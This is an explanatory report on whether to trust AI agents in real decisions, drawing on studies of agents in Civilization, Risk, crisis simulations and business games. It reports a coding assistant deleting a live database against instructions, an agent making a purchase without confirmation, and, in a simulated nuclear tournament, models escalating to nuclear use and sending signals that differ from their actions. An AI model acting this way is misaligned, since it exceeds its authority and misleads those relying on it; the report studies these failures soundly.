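# Deciding whether to deploy AI agents in real decisions, given their failures in strategy games

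## What counts as deploying an AI agent, and why test one with games?

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, pursues a goal over many steps by calling tools and acting on the results. While a chatbot just answers a question, an agent asked to arrange a trip can search for flights, compare them, pay for one and put the date in a calendar. Government departments, armed forces and companies now use agents in work where mistakes can lose money or kill people. Researchers have tested agents in long strategy games, negotiations and simulated international crises, where the agents have often overlooked visible threats, abandoned their own plans and escalated conflicts. How much those failures should matter to an organisation considering an agent depends first on what the agent consists of and how much the organisation plans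 to let it do.

### How an agent works through a task

In the flight example, the *harness*, the software around the model, first assembles a text containing standing instructions, the traveller's request, and a list of the available tools with a description of each. The model takes in this text and produces more text. To get a list of departures, it produces a *tool call*, a short structured request that names a tool and supplies the inputs, here a date and two airports. The model cannot search anything itself, so the harness runs the search, adds the results to the text and passes it all back to the model, which produces the next call. This repeats until the model writes a final answer or the harness stops it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations whose agents deal with one another, uses this loop to distinguish agents from other systems.

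A model's *context window* is the limit on how much text it can take in at one step. A flight booking fits easily, but a job of several hundred steps may not. The harness then has to drop older material, shorten it, or save notes in a file that the model can open later. Those notes are the agent's memory. The model itself keeps nothing between steps, so a plan that is no longer in the text has no effect on what the agent does next unless a tool call brings it back.

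The harness also determines what information the model receives about its surroundings. Liam Wilkinson (2026), in *I Gave an AI a Civilization to Run. It Built a Nuke*, describes a harness with 76 tools for the strategy game Civilization VI. One tool summarizes the whole game in four lines of text, which give the score, the treasury and the number of cities but no map. Enemy soldiers near a city appear only in the output of another tool, which lists the player's own units. A human player would notice them on the screen, but the agent has no information about them unless the model calls that tool on that turn. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) points out that some agents do not reliably use even the useful tools and information they have.

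Anyone who tests an agent is therefore testing a model and a harness together, as *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer Anthropic, explains. The guide also distinguishes the transcript, the record of everything the agent wrote and did, from the outcome, the state of things afterwards. If an agent reports that it has booked a flight, the report is part of the transcript, while the outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation.

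### Four levels of authority

An organisation deploys an agent when people start to rely on its output in real work, and that usually happens well before anyone lets it act alone. Four levels of authority cover most cases:

- Inform: the agent finds and reports facts. A parent asks when term starts, and the agent looks up the date on the school's website.
- Recommend: the agent proposes something and a person decides whether to do it. It compares energy tariffs and suggests a cheaper one, and the householder makes the switch or doesn't.
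- Act after approval: the agent prepares the action and waits. It fills a supermarket basket, and the shopper presses the button to pay.
- Act alone: the agent acts, and people learn of it afterwards if at all. A shop's agent refunds a customer for a broken kettle without any member of staff looking at the request.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces finer scales of autonomy back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for controlling undersea equipment remotely. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by what remains for the user to do: operate, collaborate, consult, approve or observe. It illustrates different levels with an imaginary agent asked to help a user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At the lowest level, the user plans the research, while the agent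 suggests search queries and summarises reports on request. At the middle level, the agent plans the research and does the reading, and asks the user for preferences and expert knowledge.

The model and the tools are the same throughout, which illustrates Feng and colleagues' argument that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A developer can make a strong agent ask before every step, or let a weak one run unattended on a simple, well-bounded job. The harness enforces this decision and can hold an action until a person approves it. Giving an agent a better model therefore does not increase its authority unless someone chooses to increase it.

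### Capability, tendency and reliability

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks but favours people of a certain age or gender. Suppose a hospital has such a system draw up the night rota.

*Capability* is what the agent can do when it is well equipped and trying. If testers give it complete records and ask for the fairest workable rota, it produces one as good as an experienced manager's. *Tendency*, which many papers call propensity, is what the agent usually does when it has several options. Left to itself, the same agent gives the worst shifts to the youngest nurses, although it could produce a fair rota. *Reliability* is how consistently an agent succeeds when a task is repeated or slightly changed. A second agent might have the same skill and no bias, but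 still leave a ward uncovered on two nights in thirty, or make mistakes when the manager words the request differently. A third might only be able to copy last month's rota and check it for gaps, but do that correctly every time.

Capability and tendency are modelled differently. In standard test theory, the chance of success on a task is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the task's difficulty, a sets how steeply the chance rises, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. More ability never lowers the chance of success. For a tendency, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiply a rising curve by a falling one, σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ)), and rescale the product so that it peaks at 1. Here θ is the strength of the tendency, and success is likely only when θ is between the limits l and u. Their example is a choice between $10 for certain, an even chance of $30 and a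 1 per cent chance of $500, which are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average. A very cautious system takes the first and a reckless one takes the third, even if both can calculate these averages.

In their experiments on six model families, measures of capability and tendency together predicted success better than either did alone. How much measuring a tendency improves the prediction seems to depend heavily on the task. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, extended the set from four tendencies to 28, including competitiveness and the need for power. They note that in the earlier experiments, the tendency to answer without the necessary information had an effect when the passage didn't contain the answers to half the questions. They expect a given tendency to matter in some situations and be irrelevant in others, which is a reason to start by asking what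 tendencies the job would bring out.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested the reliability of 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two sets of tasks, general assistance and simulated customer service. They ran each task five times, then reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data and made tools fail at random. Reliability rose only slightly over the period, with moderate gains on the customer-service tasks and almost none on the general ones. Most agents coped well with broken tools, but many did worse when the same instruction was worded differently. Recent models broke fewer of the rules set for them than earlier ones did, and their stated confidence was closer to their real success rate.

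One measure in that work, the consistency score, is meaningful only alongside the success rate. For a task on which an agent succeeds with frequency p, the score is (2p − 1)². An agent that succeeds nine times in ten scores 0.64, one that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that always fails scores 1, the maximum.

The chance of at least one failure also grows with each attempt. In Anthropic's example, an agent that succeeds on 75 per cent of attempts has about a 42 per cent chance (0.75³) of succeeding three times in a row. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much authority the agent has. Rabanser and colleagues write that an agent that succeeds on 90 per cent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant, because a person checks its output before anything happens, but unacceptable working alone.

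### Where agents already inform or take decisions

The US Department of War (2026), until recently the Department of Defense, lists seven leading projects in its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, a memorandum dated 9 January. One of them, Agent Network, is to develop agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Another, Enterprise Agents, covers administrative work. The secretary wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", and ordered arrangements for deploying the latest models within 30 days of their public release, which leaves little time to find out how a new model behaves inside an existing harness.

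Agent Network had launched by 28 June, when *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) reported on it and on continuing worries about how software agents are governed. The agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds, according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The department says the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". The network draws on the Palantir command-and-control work that underpins the Maven Smart System. More than 100,000 personnel use Maven, according to a Pentagon official cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

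By the department's account, these agents inform and recommend, which still gives them a good deal of influence. A commander choosing among options that arrived a few seconds ago depends on what the agents included and left out, and may have no quick way to check either.

The British case is much milder. GOV.UK Chat answers questions from the public using only guidance published on the government's website, so it belongs at the level of informing, if it counts as an agent at all. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 76 per cent at the first benchmark to 90 per cent. Many of the answers marked inaccurate addressed only part of the question. In medicine, the US Food and Drug Administration announced in December 2025 that it would offer agents to its staff for work that includes reviewing products before they reach the market.

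Companies have let agents take more consequential actions, sometimes without intending to. Rabanser and colleagues note that a coding assistant from the software firm Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and that Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a web browser, made a purchase without the user's confirmation. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, such failures are worse than a chatbot's wrong answer because people have less chance to step in before the harm is done.

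AI use is harder to observe in diplomacy. Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, find that AI is already used in foreign-policy work, and that governments and suppliers both have reasons to keep quiet about it. They screened 79,954 records of research papers and found 12 that dealt directly with evaluating AI for such work.

### Why researchers turn to games

Wilkinson, who builds AI for governments and works at the Tony Blair Institute, first tested whether models were fit for government work in the obvious way, by asking them questions about government. The test, GovBench, has 3,497 multiple-choice questions on UK legislation, parliamentary procedure and official guidance. Gemma 3 27B, a fairly small model from Google, scored 94 per cent with no preparation, and three weeks of extra training added 1.37 percentage points. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 99.26 per cent,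 or about 26 wrong answers.

Scores that close to the top make it hard to tell models apart. Wilkinson objected, more fundamentally, that the test had measured recall. A model that can pick out the correct statement about how a bill becomes law may be no help to a minister trying to get one passed.

Asking a model how it would behave doesn't tell us much more. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) challenges the idea that a model's answers show how an agent built on it will behave. Questionnaires describe situations briefly, with little of the relevant or distracting detail of a real task, and they leave out the harness. The paper describes its evidence as preliminary and the question as open, but the burden of proof seems to fall on whoever wants to rely on the answers.

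Wilkinson wanted to know whether a model could hold a goal across hundreds of decisions and change course when circumstances changed. Real government offers few safe chances to observe this. As Pozniak and Sania point out, states cannot try out a system in the middle of a crisis. The other side also conceals its intentions, and nobody can observe what a different decision would have led to. Games remove much of this difficulty. Researchers can start from the same position a hundred times, change only the model or only the harness, and compare the results. Opponents react to what the agent does and may try to deceive it. The rules determine who won, and nobody is hurt when the agent loses.

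Each scenario in *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) assigns both players a fixed payoff between −10 and 10 for every possible outcome, so the researchers could calculate which choices gave the highest total and count how often models made them. Fixed payoffs also narrow what the test covers, because the game's designer has already defined success. In foreign policy, several aims compete, and Pozniak and Sania regard defining success as partly a political act.

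Researchers repeatedly use five kinds of game. They differ most in length, and a one-move game cannot test whether an agent keeps to a plan.

- Long strategy games run for hundreds of turns and demand planning on several fronts at once; Wilkinson's CivBench uses Civilization VI.
- Negotiation games have players with different aims bargain over a deal, or make and break alliances as in the board game *Diplomacy*.
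- Crisis simulations put players in charge of states or forces in a developing conflict, with moves that range from talks to the use of weapons.
- Short payoff games give each of two players a single choice between two actions, as when rival defence ministers in GT-HarmBench decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment.
- Business simulations have an agent run a shop or a firm over simulated weeks or months, usually with money as the score.

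## What goes wrong when agents play long strategy games?

In Civilization VI, each player starts with almost nothing in the ancient world and spends hundreds of turns founding cities, researching technologies, trading, fighting and spreading a religion. There are six ways to win, so a player far ahead on one route can still lose to a rival on another. In *CivBench*, Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026) had agents play whole games of up to 330 turns against the game's built-in computer opponents. The agents used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.5, and played through Wilkinson's harness, which has 76 tools. They won three of the 23 runs that met the researchers' standards for completeness.

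The agents won three of 23 games, which is not obviously a bad record. Each game has several players, and an average player in a game of eight would win one time in eight. The researchers did not test a human, scripted or random player in the same games, so there is no baseline for comparison. All three wins came in the 19 games of the easier scenario. The agents lost all four games in the other scenario, where only a military victory counts. Andrews and colleagues call the study a pilot and decline to rank the models. They learn much more from the logs, which record every tool call an agent made and every plan it wrote down.

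### Threats the agents did not look for

The agent learns about a rival's progress towards victory, or enemy soldiers outside a city, only if it calls the right tool. Wilkinson calls this the sensorium effect. Every call also takes time and uses up space in the context window.

To compensate, Andrews and colleagues gave every agent the same playbook, more than 200 lines of instructions they had refined over ten games. They warned the agent that it would know only what it queried. They also recommended that every 20 turns it check its relations with other civilisations, every player's progress towards all six kinds of victory, and the spread of rival religions.

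To see how much attention the agents paid to the wider game, the researchers calculated a monitoring rate:

monitoring rate = strategic monitoring calls ÷ all non-infrastructure calls

Infrastructure calls are housekeeping, such as ending the turn. The rate ranged from 0.96 to 2.13 per cent across the models, and most of the other calls were for local actions such as moving a unit.

Those percentages would be low even for an agent that made every recommended check. In a game of 300 turns, the three recommended checks add up to about 45 calls. A typical turn takes between 5 and 15 calls, so at ten a turn the agent makes 3,000 in all, and making every check would give a monitoring rate of about 1.5 per cent. Andrews and colleagues also do not treat a high rate as good in itself.

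The check on victory progress is better evidence of neglect. An agent following the playbook would have run this check about 15 times in 300 turns. The models averaged between 3.7 and 10 checks a game, or one every 30 to 75 turns. They also didn't check more often towards the end of the game, when a rival was most likely to be close to winning.

The researchers found that in all 20 defeats, the victory tool would have revealed the threat at least 20 turns before the end. In eight of them, the agent never called the tool during those last 20 turns. The number was seven in an earlier version of the paper and in Wilkinson's June blog post. That looks like an addition error, because the counts for the individual models are the same in both versions of the paper and add up to eight.

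In the other 12 defeats, the agent did check and lost anyway. It may have checked too late or had no good response to what it found. In the game that ended with nuclear strikes on a French city, for instance, the agent noticed France's cultural influence only once it had no peaceful way to stop it. So the logs show that agents often failed to fetch available information despite instructions to do so. As Andrews and colleagues say, this doesn't establish that more checking would have won games.

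In one of Wilkinson's examples, the agent played as India and built a dominant position in science while France spread Catholicism across the map for 76 turns. The agent had tools for tracking religion and standing instructions to use them. In a game involving Korea, the agent believed it led in science when it was last. That error is arguably worse than a gap in its knowledge, because an agent that thinks it is ahead has no reason to change course.

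Andrews and colleagues describe the missed checks as departures from guidance, not as a lack of capability. All the agents could call the tool, but they usually didn't call it often enough. How much this counts against the agents depends partly on the playbook's wording. Earlier versions contained hard rules, such as spending any gold above 500 before ending the turn. The researchers softened these into advice to let the agents behave more naturally, so an agent that skipped a check in the reported games was ignoring a recommendation. The study did not test whether firmer rules, or a harness that runs the checks itself, would have helped.

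### Plans that stayed in the diary

At the end of each turn, the agent filled in a diary with five fields. One of them was for planning, where the playbook asked for concrete actions over the next five to ten turns. The researchers extracted the commitments from a sample of these entries and checked what the agent went on to do. The result is a measure of follow-through:

follow-through = (commitments carried out + ½ × commitments partly carried out) ÷ all commitments

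Suppose that on turn 90 an agent writes down five commitments: found a new city, build science districts in two other cities, research iron working, buy a builder, and check victory progress. By turn 100, it has founded the city and finished the research. It has built one of the two science districts, which counts as half a commitment. It has not bought the builder or checked its victory progress. Its follow-through is (2 + ½) ÷ 5, or 50 per cent.

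The real agents scored between 48.2 and 65.8 per cent. The researchers did not have enough games with Kimi K2.5 to score it.

| Model | Games | Wins | Defeats | Defeats with no check in the last 20 turns | Follow-through within ten turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 48.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 65.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 4 | 63.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | not scored |

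Claude Opus 4.6 won the most games but had the lowest follow-through. With so few games, this may be due to chance, but it is a reason not to treat follow-through as a measure of how well an agent plays.

Some of the agents were slow to act on their commitments. For the three models together, follow-through was 40.8 per cent after five turns, 57.7 per cent after ten and 63.4 per cent after 20. But the last ten turns added less than six points, and after 20 turns the agents still had not started 27.5 per cent of their commitments and had only partly carried out another 18.3 per cent. In a game involving Macedon, the agent never built what it had planned.

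These figures rest on a small, non-random sample of 142 commitments from 27 diary entries in 13 games. A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, labelled the commitments, and its labels matched those of one of the human authors on 92 per cent of a sample of 100, so the labelling seems good enough. The follow-through score is harder to interpret because, as Andrews and colleagues acknowledge, it cannot separate neglect from replanning. If a rival occupies the site where an agent meant to build a city, dropping the plan is sensible, but it lowers the score as much as forgetting would. The playbook also required the diary, and an agent that has to produce a plan every turn may write down more than it would otherwise have committed to.

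But some of the unfulfilled commitments are hard to excuse on those grounds. One was to check victory progress, which takes a single call and would still make sense after almost anything a rival did.

Paglieri and colleagues (2025) had already seen something similar in BALROG, an earlier set of game tests, where models could describe a good strategy and then fail to carry it out. Later work calls this the gap between knowing and doing. *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (2026) reports a much tighter test of this gap, using endgames from xiangqi, or Chinese chess. In each position, a search program had found that the side to move could win, and the agent had to win it against a chess engine. Twelve frontier models made 8,568 attempts. Choosing the same first move as the search program was a poor guide to success, because models often found the right move and then failed to deliver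 checkmate. The need to replan is a weak explanation for these failures, since each position was winning from the start and the agent only had to keep it that way.

### Why the final score hides this

Andrews and colleagues also recorded each agent's final score as a fraction of the winner's. This fraction depends heavily on who won, so a long, well-played game against a strong rival can yield a lower figure than a short, poor one against weak rivals. The researchers took 13 measures of performance and estimated how much of the variation in each came from differences between models and how much from differences between games by the same model. Only the share of the map explored by turn 100 clearly separated the models; the measures that did not included final score, number of cities and income. A final score reflects hundreds of decisions, so an agent that overlooks a religious threat for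 76 turns can still accumulate points for science.

A separate benchmark, also called CivBench, uses the previous game in the series, Civilization V. *CivBench* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found a more basic fault with scores. The in-game score predicts the winner reasonably well when someone wins by conquest, but poorly when someone wins by science, culture or diplomacy. For example, a player who wins by completing a spacecraft may never lead on points.

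They replaced the score with an estimate of each player's chance of winning. They trained statistical models to predict the eventual winner from the position on any given turn, using 23 features such as each player's share of technologies, cities and votes. They then averaged each player's estimates over the game, giving later turns more weight, and compared the result with the strongest player's average. In 146 of 551 games, the winner was not the strongest player by this measure, so winning alone is a noisy signal too.

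*Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn* (Liu, Che and colleagues, 2026) measures how often scores mislead in eight strategy games. When the team compared pairs of positions, the one with the higher score led to the worse result in between 8 and 68 per cent of pairs. They call these cases scoreboard traps. For example, a player that spends everything on soldiers gains points now but may fall behind later because it lacks schools and farms. For Freeciv, an open-source relative of Civilization, the team built a system that saves a game, tries different decisions from the same point and plays each one forward. On the trap pairs, their own model for judging positions was 1.3 to 2 times as accurate as ordinary language models. An agent that chooses decisions by the visible score, or a tester who grades them by it, will often favour the wrong one.

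### When other software does the looking and the moving

The failures in Civilization VI arose in a harness where the agent had to gather all its information and carry out every action itself. The Civilization V studies instead used a harness called Vox Deorum, which gives the model a written report every turn on victory progress, cities, armies and recent events. The model then sets priorities, such as which kind of victory to aim for, what to research and how aggressive to be. The game's own computer player, which volunteers have improved over more than a decade, moves the units and runs the cities. The agent therefore can't miss a threat by failing to call a tool, or forget to give building orders, since the computer player handles those.

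Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Vox Deorum*, compared two open models, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-4.6, with the built-in strategist over 2,327 four-player games. In earlier attempts, language models that ran a whole civilisation, including its units, had struggled to survive to the end. When the two models handled strategy but not units, they survived in about 97.5 per cent of games, and their win rates did not differ significantly from the built-in strategist's.

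Win rates were equal, but the models played quite differently from the built-in strategist. GPT-OSS-120B spent far more of its time pursuing conquest, and its victories by conquest were 31.5 percentage points more common. Both models also changed strategy less often. The built-in strategist did so about 52 times per 100 turns, GPT-OSS-120B 34 times and GLM-4.6 only 14. Chen and colleagues call this stubbornness, although frequent changes are not obviously better. More worryingly, a model that was losing a war occasionally switched to a setting meant for finishing off a beaten enemy, which hastened its own defeat. Chen and colleagues offer this as an anecdote and give no count. The models also put a lot of resources into wars with enemies too far away to matter. In both cases the model had the relevant facts and misjudged them, so better information alone would not have prevented the error.

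The later Civilization V benchmark widened the comparison to seven models in 307 eight-player games. It rates players on an Elo scale like the one used in chess, with the built-in strategist fixed at 1500. Four combinations of model and harness scored between 1491 and 1503, statistically level with the built-in strategist, and none was consistently better. A control player that chose technologies and policies at random, while the built-in software still moved its troops, scored 1339. The models' strategic choices were therefore much better than random and about as good as those of a well-made set of rules.

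Some agents also had a second, weaker model that summarised the situation. This raised Kimi K2.5's rating by 67 points and Qwen 3.5's by 75, but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 99. The same addition to a harness can evidently help one model and harm another, so a model's results in one harness are weak evidence of how it would perform in another.

Chen and colleagues also found that most models switched their intended route to victory two to six times a game, usually after their estimated chance of winning had fallen well below one in eight, the starting chance in an eight-player game. Claude Sonnet 4.5 committed to the science route in nearly 90 per cent of its games, even though other routes may have given it its best results. Two copies of it often played in the same game, so they hindered each other.

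The researchers advise against using similar systems for real-world decisions for now, citing these late changes of course, the over-commitment to one route, and some models' fixation on nuclear weapons. That advice goes further than their experiment, which measured nothing outside the game, and they warn against reading the results as a measure of real-world competence.

### Planning and execution in a timed game of Risk

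In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents*, Ekne (2026) separated planning from execution more directly. Agents played Risk, a game of fighting for territories on a world map, and the first to hold 65 per cent of them won. Each agent had 90 seconds to plan its turn and another 90 to carry out its attacks. If it ran out of time or broke the required format, the software running the game made a default move for it. These limits make the test more like a working system, where a good answer is useless if it arrives late.

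In the first contest, each model wrote its own plans and carried them out. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 20 of 32 games, GPT-5.1 won six, Claude Opus 4.7 four and Kimi K2.6 two. A result that lopsided would have been very unlikely if the four had been equally strong. In the second contest, Ekne had each company's model write the plans and the same cheap model, Gemini 3 Flash, carry them out. Claude's plans won ten games, Gemini's eight, GPT-5.5's eight and Kimi's six, which is about what chance would produce if the plans were equally good.

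This suggests that the models differed much less in their plans than in how well they turned plans into moves under time pressure. The evidence is limited, because OpenAI's planner was a different model in the second contest and 32 games are too few to reveal a moderate difference between planners. Still, the result fits the Civilization findings well. In a further 15 games, a stronger Gemini model that planned and left the moves to the cheap model won eight times at a total cost of $2.80, while the stronger model doing everything won four times and cost $6.28.

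Ekne also read the agents' 946 plans to see whether they mentioned winning the game. Gemini mentioned it in 58.5 per cent of its plans, Claude in 3.1 per cent, Kimi in 1.4 per cent and GPT-5.1 in 0.4 per cent. Agents gained an average of 5.2 territories on turns that began with a plan that mentioned winning, and 4.1 on other turns.

The figures don't show whether keeping the goal in view makes agents play better. Gemini wrote nearly all of the plans that mentioned the goal, but it was also better at long chains of attacks. It mentioned the goal more often when it already held more territory, so the success may have come before the mentions. Ekne makes no claim about cause. A simple experiment could settle the question by adding a reminder of the goal to every agent's instructions.

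### Measuring agents against simple programs and people

None of the scores so far measures how good an agent is in absolute terms, and the Civilization VI study had no reference players. Lucca (2026), in *Legal Is Not Good*, started by writing several reference players that use no language model. One picks legal moves at random, another follows a priority list a few lines long, and a third searches ahead for about 60 milliseconds a move. Lucca also wrote the game, a small two-player strategy game called hexfolk, in November 2026, so no model could have seen its rules in training. He published his questions and expected answers before the games, so he could not choose the most flattering comparison afterwards.

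The models were small and cheap. When Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3B wrote their moves as free text, about 98 per cent of their decisions were illegal or malformed. Lucca then had them choose from a numbered list of legal moves. They stopped making illegal moves but still lost to the random player, which Lucca had predicted they would beat. Llama won five games out of 50 and Ministral won one.

The models did poorly partly because they kept ending their turns early, with units idle and money unspent. Besides ending the turn, Llama took 0.9 actions a turn and Ministral 0.4, against 2.8 for the random player. Early endings don't fully explain the results, because another small model, from the Qwen family, took almost as many actions as the random player and did no better than it. Shuffling the order of the options made no clear difference. Two models built to choose among options rather than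 write text beat the random player, and one of them won 20 of 50 games against the priority list. The search program beat the priority list in 95 per cent of games.

Lucca did not test any frontier model, so these results don't show how the strongest systems would play hexfolk. They are useful for larger studies because they show that an agent that never breaks a rule can look competent in a log. Only a comparison with a random player revealed that these agents were playing worse than chance.

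Weak models can play better with written advice. In *TextCraft* (Alejandro H., 2026), models commanded one side in a text-based war game in which both sides move at once. Two small models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, beat middle-ranked opponents they had not practised against when given handbooks of lessons from a weak model's own earlier games. A handbook written from the rules alone led to no wins, and no handbook was enough to beat the opponent that adapted most. Models seem to pick up a strategy from written advice much more readily than the ability to change it.

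### Results from newer models

The Civilization VI games date from April 2026, and considerably stronger models have appeared since. *FM-Bench* (2026) tested 15 models on running a football club, first in a scripted world and then in a shared one where they competed for 20 seasons. All 15 reached the end, while most simple scripted managers that ignored what was happening did not. Claude Fable 5 came first in both versions. The best first-time human player finished at the bottom of the models' table, but this does not show how the models would do against an experienced player.

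The better models followed through on slow tasks. They opened contract renewals well before the deadline and stopped paying for long-term investments as the end of the game approached. But no model worked out the market's hidden prices, even after hundreds of rejected bids. Some models kept adding to their notes without removing anything, while others rewrote their plan every season. Both habits make it hard to stick to a plan while learning from it.

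The best comparison with people comes from Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, which uses a little-known board game about exploring a wilderness. An agent plays the opening part of the campaign ten times, keeping notes, and is scored on how many of 21 objectives it completes in the better of its last two attempts. Epoch AI also paid 15 people to play under conditions as close to the agents' as possible, and 13 played long enough for their results to count. Early models barely improved with practice and stayed well below the expert level. GPT-6 Astra scored above the median human on average, and occasional runs matched the best human.

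Some of that jump came from a single card that lets a player bypass much of the game's planning. The best human player had also exploited the card, but earlier models had used it without taking full advantage of it. Epoch AI accepted this as legitimate play but has since banned the card, because it wanted to test more than whether a player can find one trick.

An outside audit in July found that agents also took poor notes here, leaving contradictions in them and filling them with irrelevant anecdotes instead of long-term strategy. At that time, extra practice gave the models no measurable benefit. By October, in one version of the test, Claude Opus 5.5 reached five more objectives after ten playthroughs than after two, and other leading models reached two or three more.

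## How do agents behave in simulated crises, negotiations and contests?

Unlike the long strategy games, crisis simulations and negotiations mainly test how an agent responds when a rival pushes back or offers a deal. In an early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues put models in charge of invented nations. Most of the models escalated to more severe levels of conflict, according to the summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). Some built up arms against one another, and in rare cases this ended in the use of nuclear weapons. The escalation came in sudden jumps that followed no reliable pattern.

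Those models are several generations old. Researchers have since tested newer ones in more complex games. The most detailed results come from a tournament of simulated nuclear crises.

### A tournament of 21 nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each model played each of the others six times and a copy of itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in all. The two states, Alpha and Beta, loosely resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Alpha has better technology and 1,944 warheads but only 16 army divisions, while Beta has 347 warheads and 140 divisions.

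On each turn, a model assesses the situation and forecasts its rival's next move. It then chooses a public signal of what its state intends to do and an action, which need not match the signal. Both players commit at the same time.

The players choose actions from a ladder of 30 options. Eight are concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and one returns all forces to their pre-crisis positions. Eleven are diplomatic, economic or conventional military moves. The remaining ten involve nuclear weapons, from announcing that their use is under consideration to attacking the enemy's capital. Payne numbered the options from −95 for surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, but gave the models only the descriptions.

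The side that takes the more severe action gains territory in proportion to the difference in severity. If Alpha launches a full conventional assault (80) and Beta fires a tactical nuclear weapon at a military target (450), Beta gains territory. A lead of five points wins the game outright. Nuclear-level actions carry a 5 to 15 per cent chance of an accident that pushes the action up by one to three rungs. Only the player who suffers the accident knows it was accidental. Accidents happened in 86 per cent of the games.

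| Model | Wins–losses without a deadline | Wins–losses with a deadline | Reached 450 or above | Reached 850 or above | Reached all-out nuclear war | Actions that matched the signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 72% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 79% | 29% | 7% | 50% |

The wins and losses leave out the games that models played against themselves.

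### How often the models used nuclear weapons

Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reported that the models used nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. King's College London, where Payne works, reported that both sides signalled they might use them in 95 per cent of the games. Payne's paper includes both statements, and both could be right, since each figure corresponds to 20 of the 21 games. In the one game without nuclear use, GPT-5.2 played against itself for 40 turns, and neither side went further than saying it was considering nuclear weapons.

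The figure for nuclear use is probably a little too high. Payne counts a game if either side reached 450 on the escalation ladder, the level of a single tactical nuclear strike. But the options at 850 and 950 are only threats of a strategic strike, meaning one aimed at cities, so a game could count as nuclear use even if neither side fired a nuclear weapon. Payne mentions three times when a player made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon, so the overcount is unlikely to exceed three games.

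All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, on turn 4 of a scenario whose briefing warned that the side that hesitated would face annihilation. GPT-5.2 reached it twice through accidents, after choosing the options at 950 and 725. Claude often threatened all-out war but never reached it.

Nuclear threats rarely worked. Opponents de-escalated 25 per cent of the time after any nuclear-level action, including a signal. For actions at 450 or above, Payne gives 18 per cent in one place and 14 per cent (four of 28 cases) in another. Axios and Payne's blog post *Shall we play a game?* (2026) both apply the 25 per cent figure to nuclear use alone, which makes using the weapons look more effective than it was.

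The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none ever chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took was returning forces to their starting positions, which made up 6.9 per cent of all actions. The rules and briefings partly explain this, because the milder side loses territory and several briefings describe backing down as a disaster. But they don't explain it fully, because a symbolic gesture, which no model tried, sits only five points below returning forces and would have added almost no disadvantage.

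### What deadlines changed

Nine of the games had no deadline beyond a general limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of between 12 and 20 turns, when the side with more territory would win. Against other models, Claude won all its games without a deadline and a third of those with one. GPT-5.2 won none of its games without a deadline and 75 per cent of those with one.

GPT-5.2 also escalated further in games with a deadline. The highest level it reached in a game was typically 175 (moving tactical nuclear weapons forward) without a deadline and 900 with one. It reached 450 or above in one of six games without a deadline and in all eight with one. In a contest over mining rights set to end on turn 15, GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn and wrote that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". It launched a limited nuclear strike and won.

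GPT-5.2's opponents were slow to anticipate its escalation. In one game, Claude led by almost four points on turn 11 of 12 and mistook GPT-5.2's earlier restraint for weakness. GPT-5.2 then made a strategic nuclear threat and won outright. In another game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's repeated false alarms might conceal preparations for a real strike, but still forecast nothing worse than a threat. This failure to use its own observation resembles the gap between what agents knew and what they did in the strategy games.

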